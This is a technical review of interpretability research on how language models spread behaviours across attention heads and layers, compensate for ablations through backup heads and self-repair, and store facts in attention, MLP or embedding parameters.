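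These autoencoders have drawbacks for studying how heads share work. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues noted in *Progress on Attention* (2025) that the heads that contribute to a feature can change from prompt to prompt, and that the features describe the token that receives information but not the token it came from. Adding the features to diagrams of a model's computation helped less than the researchers had expected.

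They therefore built multitoken transcoders, which model the movement itself. At the source token, an encoder turns the residual stream into features. Each feature has a fixed list of numbers, one per head, and uses them to combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern of its own:

pattern of feature f = Σₕ cfₕ · (pattern of head h)

This pattern carries the feature to other tokens, where a decoder turns it back into a vector. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the original layer with few active features. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Some features were easy to describe, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s.

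They then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first to reach the same error. If every attention behaviour belonged to a single head, it would have needed no more. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that had no apparent connection.

The ratio does not give the share of behaviours that span several heads, because a feature that can combine heads is also more flexible and may use that flexibility for something other than undoing a blend. Many features, for example, attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, for reasons the researchers did not understand. Jermyn and colleagues said the comparison made them moderately more confident in attention superposition, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results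 shared at a lab meeting. They also found signs of sharing across layers, since one autoencoder trained on two layers together outperformed two trained separately.

### Counting the heads behind each unit

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, gives an estimate of how many behaviours span several heads. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler units, trained so that their sum matches the original layer's output. Each unit reads one direction of the residual stream at the source token and writes one direction at the destination, whereas an ordinary head reads and writes 64 or more. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes versions for two models. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and only the 64 most active write to any one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace each layer's 32 heads,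 with 128 active per token.

The researchers then traced each unit in Pythia-160M back to the original heads and counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90% of its activity. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. These figures come from an appendix, and the main text's figure of about 25%, mentioned earlier, matches them only if "several" means three or more. Between a quarter and a half of the units can fairly be called spread out, depending on whether the minimum is three heads or two. Under the 90% rule, a unit counts as using more than one head even if a single head supplies 85% of its activity.

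A unit can also span two heads because both do the same job, which is duplication rather than blending. One unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts "you" where an earlier passage suggests it, draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Both heads are known to continue repeated text. Counting heads does not show whether they contribute different parts of this behaviour or duplicate it.

An automated method labelled one unit in layer 10 "Year of birth and death", based on the texts on which the unit was most active. The label does not show that the unit helps the model recall birth years, because the unit might instead respond to years already written after a person's name, as in "(1879–1955)". To find out, researchers would need to ablate the unit and test the model on questions about birth dates.

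The division of labour is clearer for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units do the same for 62.

Lorsa is an imperfect way to catalogue attention behaviours. Groups of its units share the weights that determine where to attend, so the units are not fully independent. Most of the units never became active, and in one test Lorsa left about 11% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained. The behaviours in that unexplained part might be more or less spread out across heads than the ones Lorsa found.

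### One head with three jobs

Packing should also produce heads with several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied an early-layer head that helps the model track line width by attending from one newline to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head does two other jobs on ordinary text.

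One attention head seems to do three jobs, handling years, split words and newlines. The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends between the fragments of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, along the directions in which they varied most, all showed separate clusters for years, split words and newlines. This is good evidence that the head treats these cases differently, but not proof, since such plots can miss differences or show ones with no effect. A stronger test would replace the head with three separate heads, one per job, and check that they reproduce the original.

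Even in this clear case, knowing the head's function was not enough to fully predict its behaviour. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years up to 1986 but not for later ones. Nothing in the earlier analysis had suggested this limit.

The head probably helps the model read years that are already in the text rather than recall them. But the model would also use it on text about someone born in 1879, and on text with line breaks or long words.

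Other heads in the same model are harder to classify. One was known for picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but it has many other uses in ordinary text, including attending between two speakers in a dialogue. The vectors for these uses formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Different features mark relevance in different contexts, and these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, though they examined only a handful of examples and did not have a description precise enough to test.

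How many jobs a head has depends partly on how broadly one describes a job, as with head C in the earlier invented example. "Copy the relevant content" covers both multiple-choice answers and dialogue, but no single description covers both line widths and split words.

### Splitting the weights into smaller pieces

Transcoders and Lorsa replace an attention layer with a different network, which researchers then study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead split the model's own weights. They used their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to make the emoticon edit described earlier, in a 67M-parameter model with four layers and six heads per layer.

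The method starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of one direction, V, is present in its input and writes that amount along another direction, U. The same matrix can be split into such pieces in many ways, so the method must include a way to choose a split that reflects how the model works.

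It uses causal importance for this. A second network takes the model's activity on a text as input and gives each piece a value g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means the output depends on the piece at that token, and 0 means removing the piece would not change the output. Training pushes these values down so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

The method then tests the importance values by ablation. It multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1, which leaves important pieces intact but can partly or wholly remove unimportant ones. The output should stay close to the original model's for every permitted combination of these numbers. There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD tests some at random and runs an adversarial search for those that cause the largest error, repeatedly adjusting the numbers in whatever direction increases it. Training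 then changes the pieces and their importance values to reduce that error. A further penalty discourages pieces that are important on too many tokens, since such a piece may combine several mechanisms.

The adversarial test matters when pieces cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a score and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would accept both as unimportant. VPD also removes only one of the two, which changes the output, so it must count both as important.

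Of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 were important at a typical token. The pieces do not have to respect the boundaries between heads. A layer's query matrix is a stack of the query matrices of its heads, so one piece can have weight in all of them. The same is true of keys. Leaving aside the adjustment that the model makes for the distance between tokens, the attention score in head h is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

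score in head h = Σ (activity of query piece) × (strength of the pair in head h) × (activity of key piece)

Only the middle factor differs between heads. If a pair is strong in several heads, the same computation directs attention in all of them.

Braun and colleagues used this to study how the model attends to the previous token. One head in the second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on that token. But one query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96% of tokens, together increase attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Of the query pieces tested, the one in this pair was the only one whose removal greatly reduced that attention.

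The heads may move different information, because their OV circuits appear to read mostly different parts of the previous token's residual stream. This would let the layer move more information than one head could carry. Braun and colleagues call this evidence weak, because the overlaps between the circuits were close to those between random matrices.

In a second behaviour, the same query piece pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. This happens in nearly every head, though at different distances. In a third behaviour, the pieces that detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are" work mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. The number of heads a behaviour uses therefore ranges from one or two to almost all of them, even within one layer of one small model.

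Braun and colleagues tested how well the pieces reproduce the original model, whose average prediction loss is 2.71. The loss was 2.72 when they kept every piece and dropped only the remainder, 2.84 under random masking, and between 2.94 and 3.02 when they kept mainly the pieces that counted as important. To judge the size of these differences, they compared the losses with the original model's progress during training. The model had reached the random-masking loss after 27% of its training, and the losses under the stricter masks after 8% to 12%. The masked versions therefore lack most of what the model learned late in training.

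The decomposition also fails under a long adversarial search. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original ones, which is zero when they agree, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces ruins the output. Braun and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can add up many tiny, accidental effects, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

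The emoticon edit gives only modest support. Braun and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece of an MLP matrix to the direction for the letter "o", and compared this with LoRA, a form of retraining that adds small matrices to the model. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but did no better across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had a few pieces that seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit changed an MLP, so it does not show that one can separate behaviours that share attention heads.

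### When five heads are enough to break a skill

Some attention behaviours are concentrated in a few heads. The best-known example is induction, the continuation of repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a document, an induction head helps to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The Lorsa study measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributed to induction. One head scored 4.00 and the next highest scored 0.89. Jermyn and colleagues also found that induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction. Even a dedicated head can contain finer behaviours, since the Lorsa study found separate induction units for surnames, abbreviations and Italian text.

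A broader challenge comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They looked for heads that a model needs for a whole skill, such as solving maths problems or writing code. Testing heads one at a time would be slow, because Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Instead they switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a simple equation:

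accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the heads switched off

They fitted the equation with Lasso regression, which sets most of the effects to zero and so suits a skill that depends on few heads. They needed about 100 to 400 measurements, compared with 5,120 for a search that removes the head whose loss does the most damage, retests all the others and repeats this five times. The equation treats any interaction between heads as noise, so backup heads could distort the result, although the randomly chosen groups of removed heads will sometimes include both a head and its backup.

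Bair and colleagues then set the five most important heads to zero and tested the models on the full benchmarks. The general score is an average over four benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Model | Drop on maths, maths heads removed (points) | Drop on general score, maths heads removed (points) | Drop on programming, programming heads removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
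| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the maths heads, which were identified using word problems, also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points. Two of these heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounted for most of the drop on word problems. Bair and colleagues conclude that transformers organise skills in a modular way and that larger models do so more strongly. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because in the Qwen family the largest model lost the least on maths and the smallest lost the most on programming. The models also started from different scores, which makes the drops hard to compare.

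These results do not contradict attention superposition, because the five heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient. The skill collapses without them, but when Bair and colleagues kept only the important heads and switched off most of the others, performance was still quite poor.

Braun and colleagues observed the same difference at the level of their pieces, where a prediction can depend on one piece while many others take part in it. After "The princess lost", their small model predicts "her". Removing one attention piece changes the top prediction to "his", which on its own would suggest that the model handles the princess's gender there. The model still predicts "her" with a probability of 0.90 when the researchers switch off all but six pieces. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when they ablate the other pieces adversarially instead. Their search needed 150 pieces to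 reach a reasonably robust account, and even that was incomplete.

A head can also be necessary for a behaviour without being exclusive to it, and whether it looks exclusive depends on which other behaviours the experimenter uses as controls. In the invented table of five behaviours, removing head 1 deletes behaviour A, takes away only 10% of B and E, and takes away 65% of C and D. An experimenter who used B and E as controls would report that head 1 is specific to A, while one who used C and D would report that it is shared.

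The maths experiment used four broad benchmarks as controls, and these might miss damage to narrow behaviours such as tracking the width of a line. According to earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, the maths heads L16H21 and L15H13 attend to the first and second numbers in a sum, respectively. In the same model, the Lorsa units for the first number of "36+62=" are in layer 16 and those for the second are in layer 15. If these units come from the same two heads, which nobody has checked, then each head contains several finer behaviours for different ranges and final digits. Some of the arithmetic units are also active outside arithmetic. For example, a layer 15 unit for numbers that end in 4 responds to a football team's "4-4-2 formation", and losing this unit would hardly change a score on general knowledge.

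Bair and colleagues found a few universal heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damaged several skills at once. Removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average maths score by 81 points, the programming score by 63 and the general score by 38. They filtered out these heads before counting the heads specific to each skill. This is sensible in a search for specific heads, but the table above therefore omits some of the most strongly shared heads.

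The results may not carry over to facts such as dates of birth, because Bair and colleagues define the skills they study as ones that do not rely solely on factual knowledge. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, they found only weak localisation in Llama 3.1 8B, with overlap between the three subjects. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads seemed to hold all three subjects, and removing one of them reduced accuracy to about chance. But removing it also did equal damage to accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format, and left other language benchmarks largely intact. The head apparently served the question format rather than the hazardous knowledge. A search for date-of-birth heads that used only multiple-choice questions could also mistake a head that serves the format for one that holds the facts, so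 the search needs prompts in several formats.

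## Why does a behaviour often survive the removal of a layer?

Removing five heads can make a model lose a whole skill, yet removing an entire layer, with all its heads and its MLP, often changes little. One reason is that the residual stream still passes the outputs of earlier layers to later ones. Later layers also change their outputs after the removal, which offsets part of the loss. Both effects make it hard to tell from an ablation what a layer contributes.

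### Running a model with a layer missing

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so deleting a layer removes only one term from that total. The next layer still receives everything that the embedding and the earlier layers wrote, in the same directions as usual. In a network without a residual stream, each layer's output is the next layer's only input, so deleting a layer leaves the next one with input it wasn't trained to use.

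In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Separately, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of varied text, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without any retraining.

Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two neighbouring middle layers did even less. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order.

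A high average can hide the loss of a narrow behaviour. If one token in 10,000 is a birth year the model has to recall, getting all of them wrong lowers the average by only 0.01 percentage points. Lad and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three benchmarks of common sense, school science and word prediction, but none of the three tests one kind of fact on its own.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues suggest that some layers are more sensitive than others because layers do different kinds of work, in four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi model families.

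In the first stage, detokenization, early layers combine the tokens of a word or name. Heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one early head in Pythia-2.8B collects the fragments of long words at their last token. The first layer works directly on the embeddings. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of them, which would explain why every model needs it.

The second stage, feature engineering, adds information about meaning. Linear classifiers that predict whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences are most accurate on the middle layers. Converting the stream directly into next-token scores at that depth does not yet favour any particular token.

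In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many neurons contribute to the prediction of the next token. Neurons that strongly promote particular tokens start to appear around the middle layers and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Classifiers using a group of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than classifiers using any one of them. If a prediction is the sum of many such contributions, deleting one layer removes only a few.

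In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them. Running a block of later layers twice made the models' predictions more confident.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, several stages can overlap in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Recalling a date of birth probably uses at least the first three stages, because the model has to join the parts of the name, look up facts about the person and then raise the score of the right year.

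### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The residual stream explains how a model keeps running without a layer, but not how a behaviour can survive the removal of the parts that perform it.

The best-known case is the earlier example from GPT-2 small, in which eight heads make up for the loss of the three that normally supply "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while tracing the behaviour to 26 heads. They called the three heads "name movers" and the other eight "backup name movers".

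The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the removal. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the name of the giver, John. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had developed backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that a behaviour can survive the removal of a layer even in a model trained without dropout. They ablated the attention layers and MLPs of one such model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. For each, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit when every other output stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output changes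 and later layers' outputs can change in response.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than that layer's direct effect. If later layers only built on the ablated one, the drop would have been at least as large as the direct effect. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads when it lost one. After ablations at middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

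That 70% combines two responses. Some attention layers contributed more to the answer after the ablation. Some late MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer had stopped raising it. The second response made up a larger share of the compensation when the ablated layer was later in the model. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation matched the loss most closely, almost all of it came from these MLPs.

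### Backup, released suppression and rescaling

These two responses can look identical in an ablation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the right answer's logit is 5.0, of which a head contributes 1.0. Removing the head lowers the logit only to 4.7.

| Why the loss is only 0.3 | Logit with head removed | Logit with the other part removed | Logit with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup starts to add 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
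| A suppressor stops subtracting 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

In the first row, the behaviour has a backup, which an engineer must also remove to erase the behaviour. In the second row, there is no backup. The head and the suppressor together contributed 0.3, which is exactly what the model has lost. The interaction term is 0.7 in both rows, so it cannot distinguish them. Removing the other part alone can, because this has no effect if the part is an idle backup but raises the answer's logit if it is a suppressor.

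In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found many cases like the second row. They ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and looked at which neurons in the last MLP layer offset the loss. A few neurons often provided much of the compensation, and many of these had been suppressing the answer before the ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so there is no short list of repair neurons to remove.

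Normalisation can also offset a loss without any head or neuron responding. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

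If the old logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. But the rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, so it can't move the right answer back to first place once another token has a higher logit.

Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where nothing else can respond to the removal of a head. The right answer's logit still fell by less than the head's direct effect. Setting the head's output to zero disturbed the normalisation more than other ways of removing the head, and sometimes raised the logit. Across models, they estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, which they give as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the repair in another. They describe the figure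 as an indication of direction.

These explanations don't account for all of the backup behaviour. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the ordinary name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that the backups can copy names, but something that happens between the two groups of heads normally stops them. They also copied names in some ordinary text with nothing removed, so "backup" describes their role on one set of prompts.

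Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would make the same backup heads more important. They ranked the other heads in GPT-2 small by how much more important each became after they removed the three name movers. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other trios that did similar damage at similar depths, this figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The response therefore depends on which heads are missing, and a general disturbance of the stream would not explain it.

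### Tests on newer models

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. They studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on the task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of their signal, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (replaced by the signal for the opposite verdict). They found that the contribution of many later neurons and directions to the verdict followed a straight line:

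contribution = b + g · λ

Here b and g are fixed numbers for each later part. When g is negative, the part works against the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 followed such a line reliably, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They chose parts whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

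The formula covers both rows of the table above. With g = −0.7 and b = 0, a part subtracts 0.7 in the intact model and nothing after the removal, like the suppressor. If b is 0.7 instead, the part adds nothing in the intact model and 0.7 after the removal, like the backup. The two may therefore be the same kind of part with different baselines. The straight line is evidence against a part that switches on only when the signal falls below some threshold. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others, but as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, this does not rule out other smooth curves.

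Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This may be because changing one or two neurons should alter the length of the residual stream much less than removing a whole head.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits repair into released suppression, backup and normalisation, and gives backup the larger role. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, backup supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more heads removed, it supplied at least twice as much as released suppression. But the paper defines backup as the net change in every head and MLP except the removed heads and a chosen set of suppressing heads. If a neuron in an MLP suppresses less after the removal, that change would count as backup, so this result and Ahmad and colleagues' result may partly describe the same response under different names.

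Layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output. The pattern was absent early in training and then grew.

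When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's output shifted slightly in the direction of what was missing, especially in the early layers. Deleting a layer therefore removes some content that the next layer would have cancelled anyway, and the next layer may supply some of the rest. This compensation cannot be the general reason why models still work after a layer is deleted, because GPT-2 also works well after a deletion but shows no such pattern.

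The opposition was also selective, with some directions cancelled almost completely and others strengthened. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens in numbers and dates were among those with the most corrections. These tokens were already in the text, so the finding concerns how the model processes dates, not how it recalls them.

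### Attention information in more than one layer

A behaviour might also survive because two layers carry the same information. Multitoken transcoders that model one layer at a time cannot detect this, so Jermyn and colleagues used a different test on their 18-layer model. They collected the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain the information that heads read from each token before moving it. They then trained one autoencoder on each layer and a third on both together.

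At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. If the layers carried unrelated information, it would have needed about as many. The lower number would be expected if most features appeared in both layers, because each shared feature would be counted twice in the combined total. Jermyn and colleagues regard the result as significant evidence of cross-layer representations, in which one feature extends over several layers.

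The overlap between layers 4 and 10 is limited evidence that either layer could replace the other. The residual stream carries information from layer 4 up to layer 10, so heads in both layers can read the same information and use it differently. The researchers also chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which made overlap more likely than in a random pair. The test involved no ablation, so an experimenter would still need to remove the shared features from one layer, then from both, and measure the effect on a behaviour that uses them.

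### What it can mean for a layer to hold a behaviour

Deleting one layer can make its part in a behaviour look smaller than it is, just as removing head A or head B alone did in the first invented example. If the MLPs in two neighbouring layers can each supply most birth years, deleting either layer alone will have little effect on the model's answers about them. This is a realistic worry because Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of several middle MLPs could store a given fact.

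Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's role. If a model's first layer joins "Albert" to "Einstein", deleting it might reduce accuracy on dates of birth to zero even though the layer contains no dates. McGrath and colleagues observed the general pattern in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers had large total effects although these layers had almost no direct effect on the answer.

A layer with a small direct effect may still store the fact. Only outputs at the last token of the prompt can add to the answer's logit directly, and the model probably looks up Einstein's year earlier, at the last token of his name. There, a layer that stores the year and a layer that only joins the tokens of the name would both have a direct effect of zero. Testing other behaviours is a better way to distinguish them. Removing the layer that joins tokens should damage almost everything the model does with names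 and long words, while removing a lookup layer should damage recall of facts but leave simple copying of names mostly intact.

When researchers say that a layer of an ordinary model holds a behaviour, deleting the layer can show only that the behaviour depends on something the layer does while the rest of the model is in place. Deletion doesn't settle whether the layer's weights contain the information. Erasure depends on the even stronger claim that no other layer can supply the behaviour once this one is removed. None of the experiments above establishes that for any layer.

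Claims about a band of neighbouring layers have better support than claims about a single layer. Models tolerate changes to the order of their middle layers, causal tracing restores several layers at a time, and Geva and colleagues removed most of the information about a subject by switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers. In an ordinary model, it is more plausible that recalled facts are stored across such a band than in any one of its layers, although the band will also hold many other facts.

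## Why does ordinary training entangle behaviours?

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss depends only on the model's output, so it is the same whether one head supplies everything a prediction needs or five heads each supply a fifth. Storing dates of birth in one place, or apart from capital cities, does not in itself lower the loss. This explains why training allows entanglement. It is harder to establish whether training also favours it, and the main argument that it does rests on a proof about a network far simpler than a transformer.

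### A loss that depends only on the sum

At each step, training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter. This rate of change is the gradient, and training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, y₁ + y₂ + … + y_H, and the loss L depends on the heads only through that sum. The gradients at the heads' outputs are therefore equal:

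∂L/∂y₁ = ∂L/∂y₂ = … = ∂L/∂y_H

If the model gives Einstein's birth year too low a score, every head in the layer receives the same correction at its output. What a head learns from the correction depends on where it attends and on its current weights. A head that doesn't attend to the name learns little about Einstein, but if three heads attend to the name, each can learn part of the answer, whatever else they compute.

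### Separate directions, shared heads

Training might still separate unrelated behaviours. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using artificial data from five independent random processes. At each step, each process emitted a hidden symbol, and they merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. They trained small transformers on these tokens alone, with no indication that each token combined five symbols.

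To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of the state of all five processes. It can track every combination of states, or it can track each process separately. Each process has a three-dimensional state with two free dimensions, so the two options differ greatly in size:

all combinations: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

each process separately: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

The trained models tracked the processes separately, in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, and about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' activity. Wider models behaved similarly, even though they had room for all 242 dimensions. When the processes were not quite independent, tracking them separately made predictions worse, but the models still learned to do so first and moved away from it only later.

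So training can disentangle what the residual stream represents. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 study of transformers trained on the same kind of data, asked whether the heads divide up in the same way, and found that they need not. The model has to update its record of each process correctly, but that requirement applies only to the heads' combined output:

update of process f = Σₕ (what head h writes into the subspace of f)

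An invented example with two heads shows how much freedom this leaves. Head 1 gives 80% of its attention to the previous token and 20% to the token before that. Head 2 does the reverse. Process A needs equal weight on the two tokens, which it gets from half of each head's pattern. Process B needs 65% and 35%, which it gets from three quarters of head 1's pattern and a quarter of head 2's. The OV circuits can write the two updates to perpendicular directions, so both updates are exact and don't interfere. But neither head's attention pattern matches the one A or B needs, and removing either head damages both processes.

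In the trained models, some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one, and some handled several. How the heads divided the work depended on their number, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generated the data (the eigenvalues that set how quickly the influence of its past fades). The study also introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write. It can recover the heads' joint computation even when each head looks uninterpretable on its own.

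According to attention superposition, behaviours share heads because there are too few heads, but the freedom described here would exist even if there were enough. This freedom also means that two behaviours can occupy cleanly separate directions in the stream even when removing heads cannot eliminate one and leave the other intact.

### Several places to store one fact

Facts have even more freedom, because attention is not the only part that can hold them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many facts a small transformer can store and where. Their basic device is a weight matrix that works as an associative memory. To link an input vector e, such as a name, to an answer vector u, one adds the matrix u eᵀ. For N facts:

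W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by e₁ returns u₁, plus traces of the other answers in proportion to how far their inputs overlap with e₁. Perpendicular inputs leave no traces, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d of them. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the inputs are random vectors, which overlap slightly, the matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its d² parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, that raises the limit from 1,000 facts towards a million, though the logarithmic factors reduce the gain. But nearly every number in W then holds a little of every fact, so storing facts efficiently in one matrix conflicts with storing them separately.

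They then considered a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the matching answer, such as the year George Washington was born in their example. With S subjects and R relations, there are S · R facts. Perfect recall is possible if either the attention parameters or the MLP parameters grow in proportion to S · R, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In the attention version, the subject raises the scores of all its own answers, the relation raises the scores of all answers of its kind, and only the right answer gets both increases. This closely resembles the sum that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. In the MLP version, attention only collects the subject and the relation, and the MLP looks up the answer. Both versions need enough attention capacity to pick those two tokens out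 of the prompt.

Trained models used this freedom. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts that Nichani and colleagues could store grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, extra attention parameters made up for a smaller MLP, and accuracy stayed near 100%. Where a fact is stored can therefore depend on which parts of the model have spare capacity. This fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of several middle MLPs could store a given fact.

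*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) adds a third location for facts, the embeddings. Nichani and colleagues kept the embeddings random and fixed. If training can change them, an embedding dimension that grows only as R · log S is enough, with an MLP of similar width. In this construction, each subject's embedding is a stack of its answers, one block per relation, and the MLP passes on the block for the relation in the prompt. A set of R attention heads can select the block instead. The facts are now stored in the embeddings, but the total number of parameters is about the same as before because every subject has its own embedding.

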